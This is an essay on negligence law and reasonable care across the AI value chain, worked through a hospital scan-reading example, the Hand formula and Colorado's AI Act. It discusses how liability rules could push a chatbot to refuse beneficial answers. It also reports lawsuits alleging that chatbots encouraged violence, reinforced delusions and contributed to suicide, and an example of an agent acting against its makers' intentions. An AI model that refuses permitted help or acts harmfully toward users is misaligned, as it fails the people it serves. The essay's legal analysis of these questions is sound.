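# Reasonable care in AI: the precautions open to developers, deployers and users

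## What reasonable care is and who owes it

Reasonable care means the precautions that a sensible actor in the same position would take against foreseeable harm to other people. It is the central standard of negligence, the part of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) under which people who carelessly injure others must pay compensation. Where legislators have set few specific rules for artificial intelligence, this standard covers much of what they leave unregulated. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan argues that, until regulation is stronger, tort law will largely govern how companies develop and release foundation models, the general-purpose models that other firms build into products.

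Several parties can owe such care at once. Suppose a hospital buys a tool that reads chest scans. A medical software company made the tool by adapting a foundation model that it licenses from a larger AI firm. The tool marks one patient's scan as clear even though it shows a small tumour. The radiologist agrees, and the cancer is found a year later.

The AI firm could have measured how its model handles medical images and told its customers where it was weak. The software company could have run the tool on thousands of scans with known diagnoses and warned buyers that it often overlooked small tumours. The hospital could have tried the tool on its past scans and asked radiologists to record their own reading before they saw the software's. The radiologist could have looked at the scan again. Each of them, though, had only some of the relevant information. According to MedTech Dive's *4 questions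 about the FDA’s approach to generative AI*, a generative AI device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for anyone to test, and a company that builds on a third party's model may not know how that model works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed "master files", through which model developers could voluntarily give the agency information about their models.

Few courts have yet ruled on liability for AI harms. In July 2026, after a public consultation, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published a Legal Statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, in which six barristers, Lavy, Munden and colleagues, set out how they expect judges to decide such cases. The Ministry of Justice backs the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs it. The Statement covers unintended harm. Its main conclusion is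 that existing law can cope, with contracts settling most disputes between companies in the supply chain and negligence governing most of the rest. The drafters see "no conceptual reason why the law of negligence cannot be applied" to AI harms (quoted in Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability*, 2026).

The Statement does not bind courts, but judges may well follow it. Whittaker, who sat on the expert group that advised the drafters, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. The Statement's confidence warrants some caution, since the taskforce's job is to promote the use of English law. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the drafters acknowledge that courts may find it difficult to hold providers of highly autonomous systems liable unless tort law develops further.

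### The four elements of negligence

A patient who sues for negligence must prove duty, breach, causation and harm.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards a person or group. A radiologist owes one to the patient, and in the UKJT drafters' view it makes no difference whether the scan is read with software or with the naked eye. It is less certain whether companies further up the supply chain owe patients a duty. A&O Shearman explains that the maker of a scan-reading tool may owe one if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, that radiologists would struggle to detect them, and that the errors would cause harm. The foundation model developer is unlikely to owe one for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of its model.

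American courts tend to define duty more broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, calls duty a non-issue in most cases. But AI companies do contest it. In a federal suit in Florida, a woman alleges that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the shooter's plans and owed nobody a warning (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

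Breach is the failure to take due care. The software company would be in breach if it skipped tests that any sensible maker of diagnostic tools would run.

Causation has two parts. First, the patient must show that the harm would not have happened but for the breach. If the radiologist would have cleared the scan anyway, the company's poor testing did not delay the diagnosis. AI can make this harder to show, because a claimant may be unable to reproduce what the system would have generated if reasonable care had been taken. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) raises this difficulty for clinical claims. Second, the link between breach and harm must be close enough to justify liability, which American lawyers call proximate cause. In Choi's view, a developer has a fair argument that the link is not close enough when a third party has retrained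 the model and its behaviour has changed substantially. The argument that the model itself was an independent actor that broke the chain of causation is much weaker.

Harm is the last element. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but no one can sue. A hospital that uses an untested tool for a year and by luck misses no tumour is in the same position.

### What a reasonable actor would have known

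The standard of care is objective. Judges and juries compare the defendant with a reasonable person who does the same kind of work, and honest effort is no defence. A newly licensed teenager must drive as carefully as a professional racing driver. Choi writes that, by the same logic, an unpaid hobbyist who trains a model would have to know what any prudent modeller knows. Following industry practice is not always enough, because a whole industry can take too few precautions. But nobody has to use cutting-edge research that practitioners have not yet adopted.

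Courts compare a person's conduct with that of a reasonable person in the same role. A data analyst who cleans training data need not know as much as someone with a doctorate in machine learning. Under the *Bolam* test, which English courts apply to doctors, a radiologist has taken reasonable care if a responsible body of medical opinion supports the decision and that opinion withstands logical analysis. The care required also depends on the stakes. Under the well-known Hand formula, a precaution is due when its burden is less than the expected harm it prevents.

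Reasonable care depends on what the defendant could have known when it acted. Almost any accident looks avoidable in hindsight, so a court that judged by hindsight would hold people liable for bad luck. This rule is especially important for AI because developers cannot fully predict what a trained system will do. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, interprets the Statement to mean that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure difficult to predict. A court would then look at what the developers did control, such as the data they fed into the system and their tests of its outputs.

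How far that helps a developer depends on how narrowly one describes the harm. Nobody could have predicted that the tool would miss this tumour on this scan, but anyone who makes scan-reading tools knows that they sometimes miss tumours. Choi holds that a developer must foresee the general nature of the harm, so someone who releases a volatile system without proper controls probably remains responsible for what it unexpectedly does. The UKJT drafters come close to this view, thinking it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes them.

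Many scholars doubt that tort law can hold companies liable for behaviour they could not fully anticipate. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) traces that doubt to an assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive. The broader description of harm seems better for most ordinary failures. A developer who knows that a system is unpredictable can test it more widely or release it more cautiously.

### The actors and their precautions

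The value chain is the series of parties that supply the data, develop the model, build it into an application, deploy the application and use it. The precautions each party can reasonably take depend on what it knows, what it can change and whom it can reach.

A **foundation model developer** makes the general model. It knows how it trained the model and what its tests found. It can retrain the model or cut off a customer. Its decisions affect every business that builds on the model, but it rarely knows the patients who are ultimately affected.

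An **application developer** builds a product on that model and knows what task it is selling the product for. It can change the interface, the instructions and many of the safeguards (technical measures that stop or limit harmful behaviour or misuse), but often not the model itself. It can also reach its customers with updates and warnings.

A **deployer** is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own activities or services. A hospital that uses AI on its scans, for example, knows its scanners, staff and patients. It can decline to buy the software, limit it to certain scans or switch it off, but cannot repair it.

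A **user** operates the system or acts on its output, as a professional or a consumer. The radiologist knows the individual case, can reject the tool's answer, and can order another examination before the patient goes home.

Statutes define these roles in their own terms. The UKJT drafters also count data providers, hosting suppliers and affected third parties, such as the patient, among the participants.

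A company or person can hold several roles, because roles depend on what each one does. OpenAI develops foundation models and also offers ChatGPT to the public, so it is also an application developer. A radiologist in solo practice who buys the scan-reading tool is both deployer and user. If the hospital retrains the tool on its own images, it takes on part of the developer's work, including part of the testing that a careful developer would do.

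Most precautions for AI belong to one of five families, and every actor has some version of each.

| Actor | Testing | Documentation | Access limits | Monitoring | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model developer | Measure the model's general failures and dangers | Tell builders its known limits | Decide who may use the model | Watch for misuse and new faults | Give builders ways to stop or correct it |
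| Application developer | Test the product on its intended task | Write instructions and warnings | Restrict unsuitable users and uses | Collect fault reports and issue fixes | Design outputs that people can question |
| Deployer | Local validation: try it on its own data, people and tasks | Keep records and write staff rules | Choose which staff use it, and for what | Track errors in daily work | Give trained staff time and authority to intervene |
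| User | Check outputs before acting | Note how an output affected a decision | Keep to the intended use | Report errors | Apply independent judgement |

### Negligence, product liability and strict liability

A negligence claim concerns the defendant's conduct, while in product liability the claimant argues that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Strict liability doesn't require fault, so a defendant may have to pay even after taking every sensible precaution. These categories overlap, since some statutes make producers strictly liable for defective products. In the hospital case, a negligence claim against the software company would depend on how its staff designed and tested the tool, and a product liability claim on whether the tool was defective. Choi observes that ideas of reasonableness now govern most product liability law in the United States, so the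 contrast has faded there.

Supporters of strict liability argue that it makes the party that knows most about a risk use that knowledge or pay for the harm. Choi answers that this argument fails if AI developers do not know how to prevent the harm at acceptable cost. In that case, strict liability works only as a penalty, though Choi grants that people who think AI is not ready for public release should still prefer it.

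Hospitals in England can face liability without fault for another reason. A National Health Service (NHS) Trust, the public body that runs a hospital, owes its patients a "non-delegable" duty, which it cannot pass to a supplier. A&O Shearman reports that the UKJT drafters think a Trust could be liable for a fault in a third party's diagnostic tool even if the Trust took all reasonable steps. The Trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

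Whether software counts as a product varies by place. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. Clyde & Co suggests that radiology equipment with embedded AI might qualify, but that a chatbot on a clinician's screen may not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, intends to review the point. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive extends its definition of a product to software and AI systems. Vos (2026), in *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, expects difficulty in deciding which online services the definition covers.

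Whether software counts as a product is unsettled in much of the United States. Courts have traditionally hesitated to treat it as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In 2025, however, a Florida federal court treated a chatbot app as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and let claims against an upstream technology provider proceed, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that a 14-year-old died by suicide after forming an intense emotional relationship with a chatbot. The court ruled on the pleadings, deciding only whether the claims could go forward, and the parties settled before it reached the merits, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes.

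OpenAI, by contrast, asked the Florida court to dismiss three suits over the university shooting, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be a product, Law360 reports. Plaintiffs hedge by pleading negligence alongside strict product liability, according to the National Law Review. A negligence claim does not depend on whether the AI system is a product, which is one reason reasonable care matters however the courts rule.

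### The harms that negligence law covers

Negligence law broadly protects people's bodies and property, and it covers medical bills and lost wages that result from a physical injury. It gives much narrower protection against pure economic loss, which is lost money that doesn't result from injury or property damage. Suppose the scan-reading tool stops working for a week, and a private clinic loses its fees but no patient is harmed. An American court would often dismiss the clinic's negligence claim against the software company and leave the matter to their contract. Choi explains that such losses are hard to measure and could expose defendants to unlimited liability.

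Exceptions include professional malpractice and some data breaches. English law also allows claims for careless false statements, and Vos says a business is likely to be liable if its chatbot harms consumers by giving them false information.

American courts also often reject claims for emotional harm unless it comes with a physical impact or symptoms, though judges have loosened this restriction somewhat. The restriction matters for claims about chatbots, such as the consolidated proceedings against OpenAI, in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs, endorsed suicidal ideas and contributed to users' psychological decline. Under the traditional rule, a user who claims distress alone has a harder case than the family of a user who died.

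## Deciding how much care each actor owes

A duty of care does not specify how much someone must spend on precautions. To work that out, American lawyers often start with the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit appeal about a barge that sank in New York harbour.

### The Hand formula

On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier, with five other barges outside her. Two men from a tug that had come to fetch a barge from the next pier checked and adjusted the *Anna C*'s lines, then left. All six barges broke loose before the tug had gone a hundred feet. They drifted into a tanker, whose propeller holed the *Anna C*, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Her attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and had no good excuse for staying away.

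Hand wrote that no general rule could settle whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended, because the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. Hand gave no figures for any of the three. He noted that crews were constantly moving barges in and out of a busy wartime harbour and that some crews were likely to be careless, but also that a bargee has to go ashore sometimes. He concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours, and did not decide what care the owner owed at night.

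P times L has to mean the harm that this particular precaution would prevent, as the court's division of the damages shows. A bargee on board could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, since the two men would have ignored him, so the barge's owner recovered the full cost of the collision. But the bargee would have found the leak and called for help, and two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. The barge's owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking, as did the tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug.

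The same limit applies to software. If a diagnostic tool causes $10m of harm a year and a test would prevent only $4m of it, the test is worth at most $4m, and the developer needn't buy it for $9m. The burden, B, also includes more than money. If a check delays every diagnosis by a day, the resulting harm to some patients is part of B.

Jurors rarely see the formula. Under California's standard instruction, quoted in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, they consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted. The formula is most useful to people who must choose precautions in advance and to lawyers who later argue about those choices.

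### When several actors can reduce the same risk

Three companies could have saved the *Anna C*, and most AI systems also have several parties who could prevent a given harm. The economist John Prather Brown worked out how their duties fit together in *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (1973). Brown's model has an injurer and a victim who can each take costly care, but the reasoning carries over to a developer and a hospital. If the developer spends x on care and the hospital spends y, the total cost to society is

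x + y + P(x, y) × L

where P(x, y) is the probability of harm given what both of them do. The total is lowest when neither party could spend another dollar and prevent more than a dollar of expected harm, given the other's precautions. If courts set each party's standard at that level, and each expects the other to meet it, neither gains by doing less.

Suppose fifty hospitals each use the same diagnostic tool 10,000 times a year, and one use in 10,000 causes a harm that costs $200,000. Each hospital can expect one such harm a year, and the expected total across all fifty is $10m a year.

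| Precaution | Who pays | Yearly burden | Harm prevented | Due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developer | $1m | $4m across all hospitals | Yes |
| The same testing | One hospital alone | $1m | $80,000 | No |
| Local validation, after the developer's test | Each hospital | $30,000 | $60,000 | Yes |
| Checking every output, after both tests | Each hospital | $50,000 | $30,000 | No |
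| Checking only the flagged tenth, after both tests | Each hospital | $5,000 | $24,000 | Yes |
| Checking every output, after neither test | Each hospital | $50,000 | $100,000 | Yes |

Reasonable care requires the developer to run the test, which prevents 40% of the harm, because running it once protects patients in all fifty hospitals. It doesn't require an individual hospital to run the same test, which would protect only that hospital's patients.

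After the developer's testing, each hospital still faces $120,000 of expected harm. Local validation halves that to $60,000. Suppose staff catch half of the errors in the outputs they check. Checking every output would then save $30,000 but cost $50,000. If the tool flags the least certain tenth of its outputs, and these contain 80% of the errors, checking only those would save $24,000 and cost $5,000.

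Suppose the developer and the hospital both skip their tests. The hospital's expected harm returns to $200,000, and without test results nobody knows which outputs to flag. Checking every output then becomes due, because it would cost the hospital $50,000 and prevent $100,000 of expected harm. But it's a poor substitute for the tests, because the cost of checking and the remaining expected harm would total $150,000. With every due precaution in place, the total is about $91,000 per hospital, including its share of the developer's test.

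How much care a user owes depends on what the developer and deployer have done. *Carroll Towing* suggests that each of them can't always assume the others were careful. The barge's owner had to allow for the chance that somebody else would tie a line badly in the "haste and bustle" of the harbour. By the same reasoning, a hospital that learns that a tool was never properly tested should check more of the tool's outputs, and a developer who knows that busy doctors skim its warnings shouldn't count on those doctors to catch every error.

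Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic study of accident law, proposed a simpler approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that courts should put the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost. This works well when one party is clearly better placed to prevent the accident than the rest. In the hospital example, both precautions are worth buying. The developer's test costs 25 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents, and local validation costs 50 cents but catches errors that the developer's test misses.

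### What raises or lowers the standard

**Industry custom** is often the best available evidence of what a precaution costs and whether it works. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts generally treat a company's failure to follow its industry's safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Following them is weaker evidence of reasonable care, as the tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper* established.

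In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Forecasters had broadcast a radio warning the day before. In the trial court (*The T.J. Hooper*, S.D.N.Y. 1931), the cargo owners argued that the tugs' masters should have heard the warning and sheltered behind the Delaware breakwater. The tugs' owner had not supplied radios, and the masters' own sets did not work.

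Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, held on appeal that the tugs should have carried working radios. Only one company supplied its tugs with them, but a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and gave the barges a great deal of protection. In the opinion, which the economist Whitney reproduces in part, Hand accepted that common practice is usually prudent but warned that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Some precautions, he said, are so important that a company cannot excuse omitting them by showing that everyone else does too. Judges still quote him on this, as in a federal ruling from 2000, cited in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, about a trucker and the temperature instructions for a cargo.

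Hand still gave custom some weight, suggesting in *Carroll Towing* that it might properly decide whether a bargee could sleep ashore. The tug case concerned a cheap, proven device that one competitor already used, and some AI safeguards now fit that description. Several chatbot developers, for example, monitor conversations for signs of serious mental distress. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer who omits this readily available monitoring should not be immune if a visibly distressed user dies by suicide, though courts might set a high bar for such claims.

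*The T.J. Hooper* also bears on voluntary standards. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that frameworks such as the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already carry legal force, because American courts ask what practice is reasonable and not merely what is common. "Legal force" slightly overstates their effect. A voluntary framework shows that experts knew of a precaution and thought it practical, but a court can still decide that the precaution wasn't worth the burden or didn't go far enough.

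The new device that a profession is slow to adopt may one day be an AI system. The UKJT's Legal Statement covers potential liability for *not* using AI, according to 5RB's *Liability for AI harms legal statement published*. A doctor who ignores a cheap tool that reliably catches missed tumours could be in the same position as the tug owner without radios.

**Expertise** matters because an expert should estimate the risk better. A radiologist who has read that a tool misses small tumours cannot rely on it as a layperson might. Pinsent Masons reports that the Legal Statement expects the standard of skill and care for doctors, lawyers and other professionals to change as AI does.

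**Vulnerable people** are more likely to be harmed, or to be harmed more severely. In the hospital example, checking the nine-tenths of outputs that the tool didn't flag would cost $45,000 and prevent only $6,000 of harm. If the hospital's patients were so frail that each error cost $2m instead of $200,000, the same checks would prevent $60,000 of harm, and reasonable care would require them. A chatbot developer who knows that children use its product has to apply the same reasoning.

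Autonomy shifts responsibility towards the developer. The drafters think that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does. Liability also depends heavily on how closely somebody supervised the system, or should have. This makes sense under the Hand formula, because if nobody downstream reviews a system's actions before they take effect, its errors go uncaught, and each improvement the developer makes prevents more harm.

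The drafters are much more lenient about deliberate misuse. They think a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for what a bad actor does with its system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the company to be liable. American courts may be less forgiving. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend under which a third party's misuse cuts off liability only if it was unforeseeable, and AI companies have warned of serious misuse. But some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from such claims on policy grounds, and could do the same for AI developers.

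### Failures that surprise their makers

In Choi's view, a developer need only foresee the general nature of a harm, not the exact failure. Abungu (2026) shows in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that what American courts require depends partly on the stage of the case.

When jurors decide whether a defendant was careless, they consider the range of dangers it could have foreseen, rather than whether it could have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally negligent because they exposed others to the same range of dangers. Jurors also consider foreseeability when they decide proximate cause, which requires the injury to be of the same general nature as the risk the defendant created.

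A judge must first decide whether the defendant owed the plaintiff any duty, and states approach this question differently. At this stage, Oregon courts effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable. Iowa and Nebraska courts presume a duty but let strong policy reasons override that presumption. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case, and a developer there may win before a jury hears the evidence.

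Abungu imagines a hospital that lets an autonomous AI agent schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer argues that no reasonable developer could have predicted the error, because it arose from an unexpected interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. A court that requires this specific error to be foreseeable might dismiss the family's claim. Abungu would have judges accept instead that developers can foresee a broad category of harm, which covers injuries caused by an autonomous agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (acting against its makers' or users' intentions). The court would then find that the developer owed a duty of care, and a jury would decide whether the developer had been careless.

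Abungu's main reason is that developers choose to build unpredictable systems. They could use simple decision trees or fixed rules, which people can follow, but they prefer large neural networks because these perform better. Abungu calls such decisions "abstraction choices" and thinks it unfair for developers to escape liability by citing unpredictability they accepted for better performance.

One objection is that opacity is inherent in complex systems, to which Abungu replies that developers still chose the complexity. Another is that the whole industry builds AI this way. Abungu answers this much as Hand answered the tug owner, that a common practice can still be careless. The reply about complexity is only partly persuasive, because for many tasks no transparent system works nearly as well, and the alternative to an opaque agent may be no agent at all. Choosing a neural network is therefore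 not careless in itself, though its unpredictability can't excuse the developer. A court still has to ask what the developer should have done about the risk.

The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating raise a deeper objection, that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make anyone more careful, because nobody can guard against what they cannot anticipate. Abungu answers that plaintiffs would still have to show foreseeability later in the case, and that liability may encourage general precautions. The second point seems right, since the developer of the scheduling agent could have required a doctor to approve any delay to urgent surgery, which would have protected the patient whatever caused the error.

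The best level of description is probably the one that suggests a precaution. "AI can injure people" is too broad for a developer to act on, and the exact sequence of events in the hospital's database is too narrow. "An agent that ranks patients will sometimes rank one dangerously low" is about right, since it suggests both a test and a safeguard.

So far, developers seem to argue that they took reasonable precautions rather than that they couldn't have predicted their models' behaviour. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer used the second argument to defend dangerously misaligned behaviour. In a California suit over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly. No court had ruled on either claim when Ramakrishnan described them.

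### Unknown probabilities and losses too large to pay

Nobody knows how likely a new model is to cause a disaster, but the Hand formula can still show how much a precaution would have to reduce that probability to be justified. A $1m safeguard against a $1bn harm is worth buying if it lowers the chance of that harm by more than 0.1 percentage points. Experts who disagree widely about the size of the reduction may still agree that it exceeds this threshold. If they don't, reasonable care may require a cheap test that would narrow the range of estimates.

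The method is weakest when the threshold falls in the middle of the plausible range. Two reasonable juries could then reach opposite verdicts on the same conduct, and a developer would learn the standard only after failing to meet it. Some scholars also reject the comparison when people could be physically injured. According to Abungu, Keating thinks tort law should prevent such injuries as far as reasonably possible instead of deferring to cost-benefit analysis.

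A different problem arises when the loss exceeds everything the company owns. Ramakrishnan gives an example. A developer with $5bn in assets could cause a catastrophe that costs $200bn. It can choose among three safety programmes:

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to society | Expected loss to the company if always liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2bn | $50m |
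| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1bn | $25m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $5m |

Under the Hand formula, the company should adopt the comprehensive programme, because it costs $150m more than the advanced one and prevents another $800m of expected harm. But the company can't lose more than its $5bn. If it must pay for every accident regardless of fault, its total expected cost is $60m with the basic programme, $75m with the advanced one and $205m with the comprehensive one, so it will choose the basic programme if it cares only about money.

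Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives here, because a company that takes enough care can escape liability altogether. The figures only partly support this. If courts required the advanced programme, the company would comply, because spending $50m and avoiding liability is cheaper than the $60m it would otherwise face. If they required the comprehensive programme, as they should, compliance would cost $200m. It would be cheaper for the company to buy the basic programme and risk bankruptcy, so negligence would work no better than strict liability.

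Real companies also care about their reputations, and Ramakrishnan notes that a negligence rule lets a company's lawyers argue for better safety practices as protection against ruin. Even so, liability alone probably can't produce enough care against the largest risks. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree and recommend adding safety rules that apply before any harm occurs. Kierans and colleagues look to nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American operators' liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. They think a similar cap could reward AI developers who adopt rigorous safety standards, though they acknowledge that it wouldn't limit the damage itself.

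### Negligence or strict liability

Even if everyone in the hospital example takes every precaution they owe, the tool will still cause about nine harms a year, at a total cost of $1.8m. Under negligence law, the injured patients bear that cost. Under strict liability, the developer or the hospitals would pay it, adding about $3.60 to the cost of each use.

Strict liability need not change the precautions. A developer that had to pay for all $10m of harm would still spend $1m on a test to save $4m. But strict liability does affect how much people use a risky technology, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). A careful driver who drives twice as far causes roughly twice as many accidents but pays for none of them under a negligence rule, and so may drive too much.

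The law professor Gabriel Weil applies this argument to advanced AI. Weil argues that courts in negligence cases consider whether a developer took the right precautions, and that this fails when a model causes harm that no known precaution would have prevented. The developer was careful, but perhaps it should not have released the model at all. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can treat the release itself as careless. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there.

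Ramakrishnan is right about the law, but a weaker version of Weil's concern still holds. Although judges and juries can recognise a product that nobody should sell, they would find it much harder to say that a company should have released three models in a year instead of four.

Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm they cause but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot's advice on safe doses of a common medicine is worth $10 to the average person who asks. The developer earns ten cents per answer, and occasional misuse causes an average of $1 of harm per answer. Society is better off with the answers, but a strictly liable developer would lose an average of 90 cents on each one and would make the chatbot refuse. Under negligence, the developer would be liable only if answering was unjustified.

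Shavell and Weil would solve this by subsidising beneficial AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help, since the developer would keep the money and still refuse to answer the risky question. The government would have to subsidise particular answers in particular circumstances, which it is unlikely to do well. This reply is strong for general-purpose chatbots but weaker for the diagnostic tool, because hospitals pay for the tool and could pay another $3.60 per use if it were worth that much to them.

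A narrower proposal would impose strict liability only for abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan objects that courts have rarely applied this doctrine to people who merely sell dangerous things, and that the boundaries would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid on its own may seem to qualify, but it is less clear whether a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, would too. Drawing the line would require comparing the risks with the benefits, which negligence law already does.

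Ramakrishnan defends the negligence standard, but would let juries infer carelessness from an egregious malfunction and worries that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating their own risks.

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue argues for a no-fault federal scheme for physical injuries, similar to workers' compensation. Manufacturers and deployers would pay for all such injuries arising from the use of their AI systems, and fixed schedules of benefits would replace lawsuits. Logue sets three conditions. The company must be the cheapest cost avoider among the parties who respond to the threat of liability. Consumers must not respond to that threat, for example because their health insurers charge them the same whichever AI products they use. And the remaining risk must be insurable. Logue argues that self-driving cars and medical AI meet these conditions because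 accidents happen to different people at different times, while financial advice does not because a market crash hurts everyone at once.

The diagnostic tool fits Logue's conditions fairly well. Its nine remaining harms are predictable in number and easy to insure, and patients can do almost nothing to prevent them. Hospitals can reduce the risk considerably, however, so a no-fault scheme would have to charge more to those that skip local validation. A general-purpose model fits the conditions much less well, because its developer cannot anticipate most of its uses and its worst failures could injure a great many people at once.

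Looking for a single rule may be a mistake. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation should each govern different uses of AI or different types of harm. They also think scholars have exaggerated the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing how an AI system reached its output. A court can ask whether a company behaved reasonably, or whether its design was defective, without reconstructing the system's reasoning.

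This mixed approach handles the examples here better than any uniform rule, but lawyers will fight over which rule applies. The same foundation model might read scans in a hospital, answer a teenager's questions at home and manage someone's savings, and one fault in it could cause harm in all three places. Abraham and Sharkey point out that, over centuries, the common law has moved from many special rules towards a more uniform standard of care. They leave open whether courts can return to diverse rules for what appears to be a single technology.

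## Finding the laws and standards that set the required precautions

Juries apply the standard of care after something has gone wrong, but a company can look up some of the expected precautions beforehand because legislators and standards bodies have written them down. Which ones bind the company depends on where it does business, its role, what its system does and the date.

### Working out which rules apply

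A software company in Toronto might build a CV-ranking tool on a licensed foundation model and sell it to one retailer in Denver and another in Dublin. Which laws apply depends more on where its customers use the tool than on where the company is based. Colorado regulates developers and deployers that do business in the state. The European Union's AI Act (2024) also applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce outputs for use there.

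The Toronto company is a developer and the retailers are deployers, though the labels vary by law, and the AI Act calls developers "providers". Companies in the middle of the value chain need to read the definitions closely. Colorado's draft regulations, for example, extend duties to "midstream developers" (Byte Back, 2026).

Both laws cover the tool because it influences hiring. If it only sorted customer-service requests, Colorado's law probably wouldn't apply, because it excludes low-stakes and routine decisions (Davis Polk, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules*, 2026). The Colorado duties and California's rules on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027, and the EU duties start on 2 December 2027. California's rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). Until these dates, existing discrimination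 and negligence law still applies to the retailers.

Most of the requirements in Colorado's law don't apply to medical devices that the FDA regulates, such as the scan-reading tool in the hospital example. The EU's rules for AI in such products start in August 2028. For now, a patient harmed by the tool would rely mainly on ordinary negligence and product liability law.

### Colorado's attempt to legislate reasonable care

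In May 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States and the AI statute that came closest to writing reasonable care into law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) gave developers and deployers separate duties to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on race, age, disability and similar characteristics. Only the developer's duty was limited to the uses it had intended and agreed by contract. Both duties applied to high-risk systems, which make or substantially affect decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care.

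The Act required a developer to tell deployers what the system was for, what data it was trained on, how it had been tested and where it might discriminate. A deployer had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year and after major changes, tell people when it used the system to make decisions about them, and let them appeal against bad outcomes. Either had to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that its system had discriminated.

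A company that did all this earned a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. If the attorney general sued, the state would have to prove that the company had been careless despite taking these steps, perhaps with emails showing that it knew of a bias its reports left out. The presumption applied only to the attorney general's enforcement actions, so it would not have helped a company defend against an injured person's negligence suit.

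A company also had a separate defence if it could prove that it had found and fixed its own violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed recognised risk management standards. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk programme and the impact assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data, but they still owed reasonable care. The exemption is sensible under the Hand formula, because an assessment would cost a small firm almost as much as a large one and protect far fewer people.

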